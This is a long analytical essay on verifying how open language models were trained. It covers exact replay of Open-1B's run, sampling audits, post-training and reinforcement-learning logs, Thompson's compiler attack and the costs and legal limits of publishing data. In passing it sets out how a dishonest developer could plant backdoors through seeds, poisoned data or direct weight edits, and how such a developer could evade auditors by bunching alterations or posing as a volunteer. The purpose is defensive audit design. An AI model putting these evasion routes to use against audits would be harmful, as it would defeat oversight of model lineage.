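2. It plays the part of the first GPU, which handles four text windows of 4,096 tokens at a time. For most of the run, a GPU processes six such groups per step and adds up their gradients.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine of the cluster, adds each result to a running total, and takes the average.
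4. It repeats this for the cluster's other five machines. It then combines the six results in the order the cluster used, which is ((M₁ + M₂) + (M₃ + M₄)) + (M₅ + M₆), and averages them.
5. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

The replay software keeps in memory only the two machine totals it is currently adding and stores the others on disk, so a consumer GPU can run the replay. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs round a division by six differently, so when averaging, both the cluster and the replay multiply by a stored value of 1/6 instead.

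The hashes must match exactly. A mismatch could come from an undisclosed document, an edit to the weights or an undetected hardware error. An auditor can also use replay to check irregularities in the run. Open-1B's training code skips five updates whenever the gradient is unusually large, which happened twice, after steps 1,782 and 43,737. By replaying those stretches, an auditor can confirm that the published rule caused the skips and that nobody intervened by hand.

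Donaghy and colleagues tested part of this on their own run. Engineering problems forced them to restart training several times from a saved checkpoint, and they validated each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the checkpoints are complete, but the test ran on the developer's own cluster, so replays by outsiders on other hardware would be more convincing. Gensyn, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as a service that trains models on a network of untrusted GPUs, also has a commercial interest in the method because it needs a way to check other people's work.

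### How much of the run auditors must replay

Replaying all 80,957 steps on one machine is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the run among many auditors. The number of steps they need to check depends on how many a dishonest developer altered. The formula for sampling poisoned documents, 1 − (1 − f)^n, also applies here, where f is the fraction of steps altered and n is the number of steps checked.

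If 250 of the 80,957 training steps were altered, or about 0.3%, an auditor who checks 970 random steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes that the auditor checks only a small share of the steps. If only one step was altered, an auditor who checks n different steps has an n / 80,957 chance of finding it, and has to check about 76,900 steps to reach 95%.

These figures assume that the auditor can start from any step, but Open-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart. To check step 4,250, the auditor has to load the checkpoint at step 4,200 and replay 50 steps. A random step takes about 50 steps of replay on average, so checking 970 of them separately would take about 49,000. Replaying whole stretches between checkpoints takes much less compute per checked step, because every replayed step counts as checked. The run has 810 of these stretches. At the speeds that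 Donaghy and colleagues report, replaying a typical one would take about a day on a single GPU of the type they used for training.

The table shows what it takes to have a 95% chance of finding an alteration.

| Steps the developer altered | Single steps to check, if auditors could start anywhere | 100-step stretches to replay | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, scattered at random | about 970 | 10 | 1.2% |
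| 250 in a row | about 970 | about 510 | 63% |
| 1 | about 76,900 | 770 | 95% |

An auditor who checks ten random stretches of training covers about 1,000 steps, so alterations scattered throughout the run are easy to find. But 250 altered steps in a row may fit into three stretches, and most random samples of ten would miss all three. More frequent checkpoints would help auditors find these alterations but would require more storage.

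A developer who expects an audit would therefore bunch the alterations together. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fit into one Open-1B step, which covers 4.7 million tokens for most of the run. They scattered their documents, however, and a backdoor planted in a single step might not last. But a developer could also edit the weights directly between two steps. An auditor who suspects the developer should plan for one altered step, which means replaying nearly the whole run.

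If volunteers chose stretches at random, many would repeat each other's work. It would take about 2,400 of them, each replaying one stretch, to have a 95% chance of covering a particular stretch. Assigning the 810 stretches from a shared list would be far more efficient, but volunteers would then have to rely on each other. The developer could sign up under another name, take the altered stretch and report a match. False reports of a mismatch are less of a problem, because anyone can replay the stretch to check. Each stretch needs only one honest auditor, so the list should assign several unrelated people to each.

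### What a complete replay proves

The stretches also have to join up. Let c₀ be the state that the seed produces before training, c₁ to c₈₁₀ the states at the end of each stretch, and R the replay of one stretch. The auditors need to confirm that

c_j = R(c_{j−1}) for j = 1, …, 810

and that c₈₁₀ contains the released weights. They must generate c₀ from the seed themselves, since a developer could otherwise start from weights that already had a backdoor. If all of this holds, the published recipe produced the published weights. Nobody added undisclosed data during pretraining or edited the weights between steps, unless the replay software itself is at fault. If auditors replay only 40% of the stretches, a single altered step has a 60% chance of being in the part that nobody checked.

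A complete replay shows whether the published data produced the published weights, but not whether that data contains anything harmful. Every hash would still match if the data were poisoned. People and language models often fail to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, even when they can read all of it, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that the audit lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

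A replay makes the search for poisoned documents more precise because it shows exactly which documents the model trained on and at which step. Open-1B's training stopped before it had used all the published text, so about 37 million of the 332.2 million documents never reached the model. An auditor who finds a suspicious document can check whether the model trained on it and, if so, compare the model's behavior at the checkpoints just before and after that step.

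## What besides the pretraining data must be open and checked?

A complete replay of Open-1B's training would show where its weights came from, but Open-1B is a base model that hasn't been trained to answer people. A chat model also goes through post-training. Pretraining and post-training both depend on code, random numbers, software libraries and small text files that a search of the pretraining data doesn't cover, and any of these can introduce a behavior.

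### Training code, loss and architecture

Training code matters because it determines what a model learns from each piece of text. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, which averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks, and trained it in two ways on the same replies written by Qwen3 32B. Training it to imitate the replies lowered its average to 64.5, while training it to prefer them over those of a much weaker model raised its average to 72.9. An auditor who read only the Qwen replies could not have predicted either result.

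Code can also change a model by accident. In an early Open-1B run, Donaghy and colleagues noticed the gradients creeping upward after about 116 billion tokens. The cause was a flaw in their attention code that set part of the gradient to zero. A replay of that run would have reproduced the flaw, and every hash would have matched. The auditor therefore has to read the code as well as rerun it, starting with the loss. For each token, Open-1B's loss is

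loss = −log p + 10⁻⁴ · (log Z)²

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and Z is the sum that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. The second term keeps those scores from growing too large. An auditor can check that the code contains these two terms and nothing else that affects the weights, apart from documented rules such as weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. The developer should also record which version of the code ran at each step, since a long run may include repairs. Open-1B's run had seven segments.

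The architecture determines how the model uses its weights, so an undeclared component could change its behavior even if all the data were clean. One simple check is to count the weights. According to Donaghy and colleagues' description, each of Open-1B's 24 layers needs about 10.5 million weights for attention and 34.6 million for the rest of the layer. The two tables that convert tokens into internal activity and back have 262.7 million weights each. That makes

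24 × 45.1 million + 2 × 262.7 million ≈ 1.61 billion

which matches the published total. A surplus would have needed an explanation. The count cannot show whether the software uses those weights as described, so the auditor should also write the model's code independently from the description and check that it gives the same outputs.

### Random seeds, starting weights and data order

The random numbers used in training matter because they set the model's starting weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some simple classifiers a trainer who controls only these numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the full model and training data.

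The proof does not cover language models. But it does mean that an auditor cannot count on finding every backdoor by studying the finished weights more carefully, and that testing whether the random numbers look random is not enough. The auditor has to check where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- The auditor supplies the random numbers.
- The developer proves that it drew them correctly.
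- Several servers generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

For an open model, the first is probably the easiest. The developer could publish a hash of the data and code, and an outsider could then choose the seed. Choi and colleagues' protocol calculates the seed from a hash of the dataset and a number that the developer picks, so the developer can still try several numbers and keep a favorite. Open-1B's seed is 42, which programmers use so often that it raises little suspicion. Its starting weights come from Philox, a published random number generator, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations. An auditor could write separate code to generate these weights and compare them with the first checkpoint.

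Backdoors that come from poisoned examples have less protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples, someone with the weights can reconstruct that condition from as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. This helps after an auditor has collected examples that set off the backdoor, but it does not help find the first one. A backdoor with cryptographic protection must enter the model another way, such as through the random numbers or a direct edit to the weights. Auditors would look for these in the lineage check rather than in the data.

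Data order matters because the same documents in a different order produce a different model. Publishing the rule and seed that generate the order is better than publishing a list, because anyone can regenerate the order from them, while a list doesn't show how the order was chosen. In Open-1B, the chance that a source supplies the next document is proportional to its share of the tokens divided by its average document length. DCLM-Baseline, the large web collection, should therefore supply about 72% of the documents, and Proof-Pile-2, a mathematics collection with much longer documents, about 1.6%. An auditor can count the documents from each source in a stretch of the run to see whether the published rule was followed.

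### Datasets from other people

A developer who uses someone else's dataset inherits whatever its makers added or overlooked. Open-1B's pretraining text comes from four public collections, one of which combines three others. From the collection of educational web pages, Donaghy and colleagues kept only those that a classifier had scored 3 or higher, about a quarter of the total. That classifier is part of the recipe because it helped determine the text the model was trained on.

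To check this stage, an auditor needs the exact version of each dataset, a hash of every file, the filtering code and the weights of any classifier. With the unfiltered pages as well, the auditor could rerun the filter and see whether it keeps the same pages. If some of this is missing but the developer publishes the final mix, the auditor can still read everything the model trained on, though they may not know why a particular document is there.

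### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Post-training matters most for how a model treats its users, including what it refuses to do and whose interests it favors. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The developer should publish every prompt and reply, who or what wrote each reply, the filters used on the data, and the settings and order of training.

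Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, on about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, wrote many of the replies on mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies to chat and safety prompts, which are the closest to everyday conduct. Only the weights of these two models are public, so an auditor can read their replies but not the data they were trained on. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other developers or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning, but such a filter can remove only what shows in the text.

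The last part of this stage was not ordinary training. The researchers tried several learning rates, compared the resulting models on benchmarks and with informal questions, and then averaged two of them:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

Replaying this stage requires reproducing both runs and using the same α. A replay cannot reproduce the researchers' judgment in choosing those two runs, so the developer should also publish the rejected candidates and their scores.

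The next stage uses pairs of replies. Olmo 3 Think used a method called direct preference optimization, whose usual loss for a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the reply's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the model at the start of this stage, β is a setting, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one. An auditor needs the pairs, the starting checkpoint and β to replay this stage.

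The model also learns from the rejected replies. If they were longer than the preferred ones, the model would learn to be brief, even though no reply mentions length. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately filtered only the preferred replies in their 200,000 pairs. An auditor has to read both kinds of reply and look for consistent differences, as Goodfire did with a related Olmo dataset.

Checkpoints from after each training stage make it easier to find where a behavior came from. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 to follow how post-training changes the way models express what they represent internally. If a model first favors one company after preference tuning, the auditor can begin with that stage's 200,000 pairs instead of trillions of tokens.

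### Why reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to replay

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring replies, but the model writes the replies itself. For Olmo 3, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and each reply i gets an advantage

A_i = r_i − (average reward of the group)

where r_i is its reward. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

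Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior considerably. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 Think 32B 750 steps of this training, then continued to 2,300 steps to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its score on a test of general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

In pretraining, the batches b₁, b₂, … exist before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, each batch depends on the model:

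b_t = G(s_{t−1}, q_t, z_t)

s_t = U(s_{t−1}, b_t)

G is the process of writing and scoring replies, q_t is the set of prompts, and z_t is the set of random choices. In pretraining, a rounding difference changes the weights slightly but leaves the next batch the same. In reinforcement learning, a rounding difference can change one word of a reply, then the rest of the reply and its score, and then everything the model trains on afterward.

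Ettinger and colleagues also designed their system for speed, which makes the training harder to repeat exactly. Some GPUs generate replies while others update the weights, and the generating GPUs receive new weights without stopping. This makes generation up to four times faster, but one version of the model may begin a reply and the next version may finish it. The system also keeps collecting replies until it has enough useful ones, so the contents of a batch depend on which replies finish first. For programming tasks, a cloud service runs the model's code against tests, some of which penalize slow programs, so a busy computer could change a score.

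### What verl's full determinism mode covers

Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe a setting that removes many of these differences in verl, a software library for reinforcement learning. In the version of their guide from June 2026, it works at five levels:

1. The training software uses fixed seeds and, where they exist, deterministic routines.
2. Every process in the run receives the same settings.
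3. The software that writes replies gives results that do not depend on which requests it handles together, and each request starts from a fixed seed.
4. Each prompt has a fixed place in the queue and a fixed rule for choosing a server, so timing has no effect.
5. If a separate reward model scores the replies, it handles one request at a time.

With all of these on, two identical runs produce reward curves that match bit for bit. Training in this mode typically processes 10% to 30% less text in the same time, and much less with a reward model. Hu and colleagues recommend it only for debugging, testing and research.

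This mode would help an outside auditor but would not be enough. It does not cover conversations in which the model uses tools over several turns, because tool response times vary between runs. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and the software only gives a warning about them. The guide's test of the whole training process compares reward curves over five steps on two GPUs, and matching rewards are weaker evidence than matching weights. The mode also guarantees the same result only for identical runs on the same hardware.

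### Replaying from logged replies

If the developer logged the replies the model wrote during training, an auditor does not need to regenerate them. The auditor can repeat each update on the logged replies, just as with documents in pretraining.

The log needs the prompts, replies and rewards in the order training used them. For Olmo 3, it would also need the probability that the software generating the replies gave each token, because Ettinger and colleagues' loss uses it to correct for differences between that software and the training software. To let others regenerate the replies, the developer would also need to record the random seeds and which version of the weights generated each part of a reply.

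The auditor can then ask three questions:

- **Do the logged batches produce the published weights?** With bitwise reproducible arithmetic, this check can be exact.
- **Are the rewards right?** The auditor can rerun the mathematics checker, the programming tests and any model that acted as a judge.
- **Did the model really write these replies?** If regeneration is impossible, the auditor can calculate how probable a sample of them is under the nearest checkpoint. Text from another source would often stand out, though not always.

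The first check is the most valuable. If it succeeds at every step, only the logged text and rewards shaped the weights in this stage, even if the model did not write all of that text. The auditor can search the log like any other training data.

Storing the replies should not be a serious obstacle. Ettinger and colleagues measured an average length of 14,628 tokens for replies limited to 32,000. A million replies of that length would take up about 117 gigabytes, at four bytes for each token and four for its probability. Repeating only the updates, using the stored replies, also avoids most of the computation. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, writing replies used about 5 times as much computation as updating the weights for the 32-billion-weight model, and about 14 times as much for the smaller model.

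### What Olmo publishes of its post-training

The table shows the data that Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3 Think 32B.

| Stage | Published data | Source of the replies and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.25 million prompts with replies | mostly existing open datasets, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of replies | Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred replies and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones |
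| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts with material for scoring | Olmo wrote the replies; fixed rules, tests and Qwen3 32B scored them |

Besides the code, logs and checkpoints, Olmo's developers published the instructions for the judge. Their list of released items has no separate entry for the replies that Olmo generated during reinforcement learning. The training logs may contain some of these replies, but an exact replay of the reinforcement learning would need all of them.

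The model that judges replies during reinforcement learning needs especially careful checking. General chat makes up about a fifth of the prompts, and Qwen3 32B scores each reply to them between 0 and 1. If this judge slightly favored a political view, training would push Olmo toward it, even though nobody had written that view into the prompts. An auditor can download the judge and compare its scores for replies that differ only in the view they express. But Qwen's training data are not public, so the auditor cannot search them for the source of a bias.

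### Compilers and Thompson's lecture

Numerical libraries and compilers matter because they turn readable code into the calculations a chip performs, and those calculations may differ from what the code describes. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a compiler can contain something that does not appear in its source code.

He began with a harmless example. The compiler for the programming language C is itself written in C. Suppose its programmers want it to recognize "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, character number 11. The first time, they have to write the number 11 in the source. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number with "\v", because the compiler already translates "\v" to 11. From then on, each compiler builds the number into the next one, although it no longer appears in the source.

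Thompson used the same principle to make a compiler that inserted a hidden flaw into a login program. The compiler also added this behavior to every new version of itself, even after he had removed all traces of it from the source. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from an untrusted compiler.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling and presented it in full in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose that an auditor has a suspect compiler A, its source code S and an unrelated compiler T:

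1. The auditor compiles S with A and confirms that the result is A again.
2. The auditor compiles S with T. The result, B₁, has different bits from A because T translates code differently, but it should do what S describes.
3. The auditor compiles S again, this time with B₁, to get B₂.
4. The auditor compares B₂ with A. If A is honest, A and B₁ behave in the same way, so they should turn S into identical files.

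If the files match, A contains nothing beyond what S describes, unless T has the same hidden addition. The method works even if T is slow or has unrelated faults. Compilation must be deterministic, since otherwise the files could differ when A has no hidden addition.

Reproducible builds do not replace Wheeler's check. Projects such as Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have worked for years to make their software build identically on independent machines. But if every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted file.

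### What this means for Open-1B

Open-1B's training run and its replays use RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call "a proprietary library". If the library did something undisclosed, every replay would do it too, so the hashes would match and not reveal it. "Proprietary" may refer only to who owns the library, which matters less to an auditor than whether outsiders can read its source code and build it themselves.

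RepOps runs on several kinds of chip, so a fault in one chip or compiler would probably produce a mismatch on another. But the versions for different chips come from the same company, so they could share an undisclosed rule.

A second library written by independent programmers would be a better test, much like Wheeler's unrelated compiler. RepOps suits this because it gives one exact result for each operation. If Gensyn published a full description of the order of additions and the rounding rules, another team could write a simple, slow version and replay some of the same steps. If the hashes differed, the auditors could find the first operation where the two libraries gave different results, as in Arun and colleagues' procedure, and check it against the description. Matching hashes would be strong evidence that RepOps did only what was described in those steps.

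### The chat template and system prompt

A chat template is a small file that turns a conversation into a single text for the model, with markers that show who is speaking. Many models also come with a default system prompt. Both can affect every answer without changing the weights, so a perfect replay of training would not reveal a change to either.

Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which correcting the prompt template improved a model's test scores more than reinforcement learning did. The developer should therefore publish the template and default system prompt used in post-training, as well as those released with the finished model, and explain any differences.

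The template and system prompt files are easy to audit because they are short. Kaneko treats them as part of the input that someone with the model can inspect, so anyone who reads them can see a secret they contain. Templates can contain simple programming logic, so the auditor should read them as code. Behavior tests should use the exact files that users receive, and the auditor can repeat the tests with a plain template and no system prompt to see what the files change. These checks work for a model that people download and run themselves, but a company that offers the same model online can add its own system prompt, which is not in the published files.

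## What do retraining and verification cost, and what keeps data unpublished?

Repeating a training run requires paying for computing time and obtaining the data. Open-1B gives the best measure of the computing cost because it compares the running time of its exactly reproducible software with that of ordinary software on the same machines. Unpublished data is a different obstacle, since a larger budget does not remove a copyright claim.

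### How much slower exact training is

Donaghy and colleagues trained the same model design on the same stream of text in three ways and measured how many tokens each processed per second. One used PyTorch, the most widely used training software, with 16-bit numbers. The other two used RepOps, one with 16-bit numbers and the other with the 8-bit arithmetic the team chose for the real run.

| Machines (eight GPUs each) | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch's lead over RepOps, 8-bit |
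|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

With 16-bit numbers on one machine, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch. The 8-bit version does better partly because chips add whole numbers without rounding. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, so RepOps can use the fastest circuits.

The gap narrows on six machines because PyTorch spends more of its time waiting for the cluster's slow network, which slows a fast program proportionally more than a slow one. Exactness doesn't take less computation there. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to 6.8.

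These figures leave out state hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six machines. With hashing on, as in the real run, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. Donaghy and colleagues hash on the CPUs and expect to remove nearly all of the added time by hashing on the GPUs.

Adding gradients in a fixed order also took longer. For one large block of gradients, the fixed-order method took 0.55 seconds on two machines and 2.8 seconds on six, compared with 0.49 and 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's standard software. The method combines the machines' gradients in pairs, so it needs extra rounds on six machines because six is not a power of two. A developer who trains on four or eight machines would avoid some of that delay.

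The slowdown also affected the model's quality. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size, averaged 61.5. On trivia questions, Open-1B scored 30.0 and OLMo 2 1B scored 50.1. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of training. Slow software and a limited budget restricted Open-1B to 400 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion. At PyTorch's speed, the same cluster could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens in the same time.

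The 8-bit arithmetic may be a smaller second cause. When the same design was trained in ordinary 16-bit software, the training losses of the two models slowly diverged, ending about 0.2 apart. A gap of that size means one model typically gives the correct next token about a fifth more probability than the other.

### Arithmetic that never rounds

RepOps gets matching bits by making every chip round in the same order. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid rounding altogether. They train with 4-bit numbers, each of which is one of a few values between −6 and 6, multiplied by a power of two shared with 31 neighbors. Counted in halves, those values are whole numbers from −12 to 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144 in size. Chips add the products in a 32-bit format that holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly. If all the products had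 the same scale, a chip could add about 116,000 of them without rounding.

In practice the scales differ, which uses up some of that room. The software therefore checks whether a sum is safe. Written in a common unit, the two rows being multiplied consist of whole numbers a_k and b_k, and no order of addition can cause rounding if

Σ |a_k · b_k| < 2²⁴

Working out that sum would take as long as the multiplication itself. CertiSum uses a quick upper limit instead:

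Σ |a_k · b_k| ≤ min(L_a · M_b, M_a · L_b, √(Q_a · Q_b))

For each row, L is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, M is the largest absolute value and Q is the sum of the squares. The software collects all three while it converts the numbers to 4 bits. If the limit is below 2²⁴, the chip's fast answer is certainly exact. Otherwise, the software tries tighter limits, and if those also fail, it recalculates the result exactly. On educational web text, 99.2% of the results fit in the 32-bit format.

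On larger inputs, this made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% longer than the same 4-bit training without the guarantee. Those steps still took no longer than ordinary 16-bit training steps on the same AMD chips, but steps on smaller inputs sometimes did. One AMD GPU and one NVIDIA GPU produced identical training states for all 200 steps of the test, as did four AMD GPUs and four NVIDIA GPUs. The result also stayed the same when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and how they divided the work among them, including splitting the work inside a single layer, as the largest models require.

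This is a far smaller penalty than Open-1B's, but the evidence so far comes from 200 steps on at most four GPUs. The method also needs recent chips with built-in 4-bit arithmetic, and its speed depends on the text, with steps taking 16% to 22% longer on source code than on web text.

An auditor who rents the same type of GPU as the developer doesn't need results to match bit for bit across different chips. Rhyner and colleagues list an NVIDIA training system, Megatron Core, that can repeat runs exactly on an unchanged setup, with 2% extra time. The developer must have turned this mode on from the start, and the auditor has to copy the developer's cluster layout, so this approach suits a well-funded auditor better than a volunteer.

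### What Open-1B cost

Open-1B trained for 27.8 days on 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs:

48 × 27.8 × 24 ≈ 32,000 GPU-hours

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), completed rentals in mid-October averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, the run would cost $88,000 to $113,000. Training in PyTorch would have taken about 4,700 GPU-hours and cost $13,000 to $17,000, so exactness accounts for most of the run's cost.

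These prices may already be too low. H100 rents had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports another weekly rise in late November.

For most of the run, a training step took 28 seconds on all 48 GPUs, or about 22 GPU-minutes, which costs $1.02 to $1.32. Replaying a step should be cheaper because a single GPU doing all the work in sequence never waits for the network. At the speed measured on one machine, that GPU would need about 15 minutes per step, so replaying the whole run would take about 21,000 GPU-hours and cost $58,000 to $75,000.

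The number of people who can share that work depends on how often the developer saved a checkpoint. Open-1B's full training state takes up about 16 gigabytes, because each weight takes two bytes and each of its two running averages takes four. The table shows what one complete replay would require if checkpoints were more frequent than the published ones.

| Checkpoint saved every | Storage | Volunteers, one stretch each | Time per volunteer on an H100 |
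|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (as published) | 13 terabytes | 810 | about 26 hours |
| 10 steps | 130 terabytes | about 8,100 | about 2.6 hours |
| 1 step | 1.3 petabytes | about 81,000 | about 16 minutes |

Renting an H100 to replay one of the published stretches of training would cost $71 to $92, which many enthusiasts could afford. A home GPU would avoid the rent but take longer. If three unrelated people replay each stretch, so that one dishonest volunteer cannot hide an alteration, the total rises to between $174,000 and $224,000, about twice the cost of the original training.

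Gensyn says it would be too expensive to have a trusted party redo every task on its computing market. Arun and colleagues' referee needs little computing power, but for a fully open model someone still has to pay for the second run.

### What larger models would cost

A common rule of thumb estimates the size of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, running the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating the gradient takes about four more operations per weight. By this count, training Open-1B took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.6 × 10²¹ without its two token-conversion tables. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is 130,000 to 190,000 times as many.

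The next table gives the cost of one ordinary training run, without exact reproducibility, at the October rates. The estimates assume that the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed, as PyTorch did on one machine. The estimate for Open-1B instead uses the slower speed that PyTorch reached on six machines.

| Model | Operations | H100 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 4,700 | $13,000–$17,000 |
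| First OLMo, 7 billion weights | 1.0 × 10²³ | 72,000 | $200,000–$250,000 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 790,000 | $2.2–$2.8 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $12–$15 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $950 million–$1.2 billion |

These are rough estimates of computing costs and exclude failed runs, staff and storage. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. Their figure includes post-training, so the estimate in the table is about the right size.

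If Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 with RepOps and the slowdown had stayed between 5.2 and 6.8 times, the run would have cost $11 million to $19 million. A developer with a fixed budget would have to give up most of the model's training to make it exactly checkable. I suspect this is the main reason the only model with such a record is so small.

### Who could pay for which check

Ai2 says that universities, non-profit institutes and smaller labs often depend on published models and data because they cannot reproduce them from scratch. The table supports this for models the size of Olmo 3. A university lab with $100,000 could pay for a complete replay of Open-1B, or retrain it five times with ordinary software for $64,000 to $83,000. It could not afford a tenth of one Olmo 3 run, but it could still search the data and repeat some of the shorter post-training stages.

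Governments and public computing programs can afford more retraining. The UK AI Security Institute helped train O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, each of which would cost $43,000 to $56,000 at October rates. Apertus was trained on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer, so a country with a similar machine could retrain a model of that size. But public machines have long queues, and an audit that might find nothing is unlikely to get much time on them.

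Checking random stretches is the cheapest way to test a large run. Replaying ten of Open-1B's stretches, 1.2% of the run, is usually enough to catch scattered alterations, but it would usually miss a change to only one step. Replaying the same share of a hypothetical exact Olmo 3 run would cost $140,000 to $230,000, which a research grant or a group of auditors pooling their money could cover. The volunteers would also need better equipment, because the training state of a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 320 gigabytes, more than any home GPU can hold.

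An ordinary retraining of a model like Grok 4 would cost about a billion dollars. Only a rival developer or a large government could pay for it, and neither could start without data that xAI has not published.

### Why developers don't publish their data

Copyright is the best-known reason training data stays unpublished. A court may allow a company to train on a book but still forbid it to distribute copies, which publishing the dataset would do. European copyright exceptions for automated text analysis likewise let people copy works to analyze them but not republish them.

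Publishing training data also shows authors which of their works a developer used. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the case that September for $1.5 billion. A company that holds pirated copies therefore has a strong reason to keep its data private, even if it doesn't object to audits.

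People who publish training data risk having it taken down, as happened with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. Books3 made up about 12% of The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. Its host removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. An auditor who respects the takedown cannot rebuild Pythia's training batches, even though the order of the documents is public, because practically every batch includes some text from those books.

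A hash partly solves this problem because it can be kept after the data is deleted. If a developer publishes the hash of each file, a library that lawfully holds a copy can still confirm that its copy matches the original. Publishing links instead of the content itself, as LAION did, avoids distributing copies, but linked pages change and disappear, and an exact replay of training needs identical data.

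Privacy is harder to work around. Web text includes names, addresses and accusations, and European law gives people a right to ask for their personal data to be erased. A developer can delete a record from its own files but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Post-training data may include conversations with real users, which companies can hardly publish. These conversations would be among the most useful material for an auditor looking for a secret loyalty.

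Contracts also keep data closed. Companies increasingly pay for text. Google, for example, reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. A seller has little reason to let the buyer publish the text, because others could then use it without paying. Even Open-1B's data carries some legal uncertainty. Donaghy and colleagues describe its four sources as permissively licensed, but the people who compile and license a collection of web pages don't own the pages.

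Some data could stay private for purely commercial reasons. How developers choose and filter text greatly affects a model's quality, and they spend heavily on both. Publishing a dataset would also reveal whether a developer had trained on a rival's output in violation of the rival's terms, or on questions from the tests whose scores it advertises.

Training on text that anyone may republish avoids most of the legal problems. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights, that did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Those Llama models were well behind the best models by 2025, so a developer who wants the strongest possible model will probably still use text that it can't publish.

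### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, with an extra two years for older ones, and it also covers open-weight models. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, asks for a description of each kind of source:

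- **Public datasets:** the names of the large ones.
- **Web pages the company collected itself:** the names of the top 10% of websites by amount of text. Smaller companies can name fewer.
- **Licensed data, user data and synthetic data:** general descriptions, with little detail about the contents.

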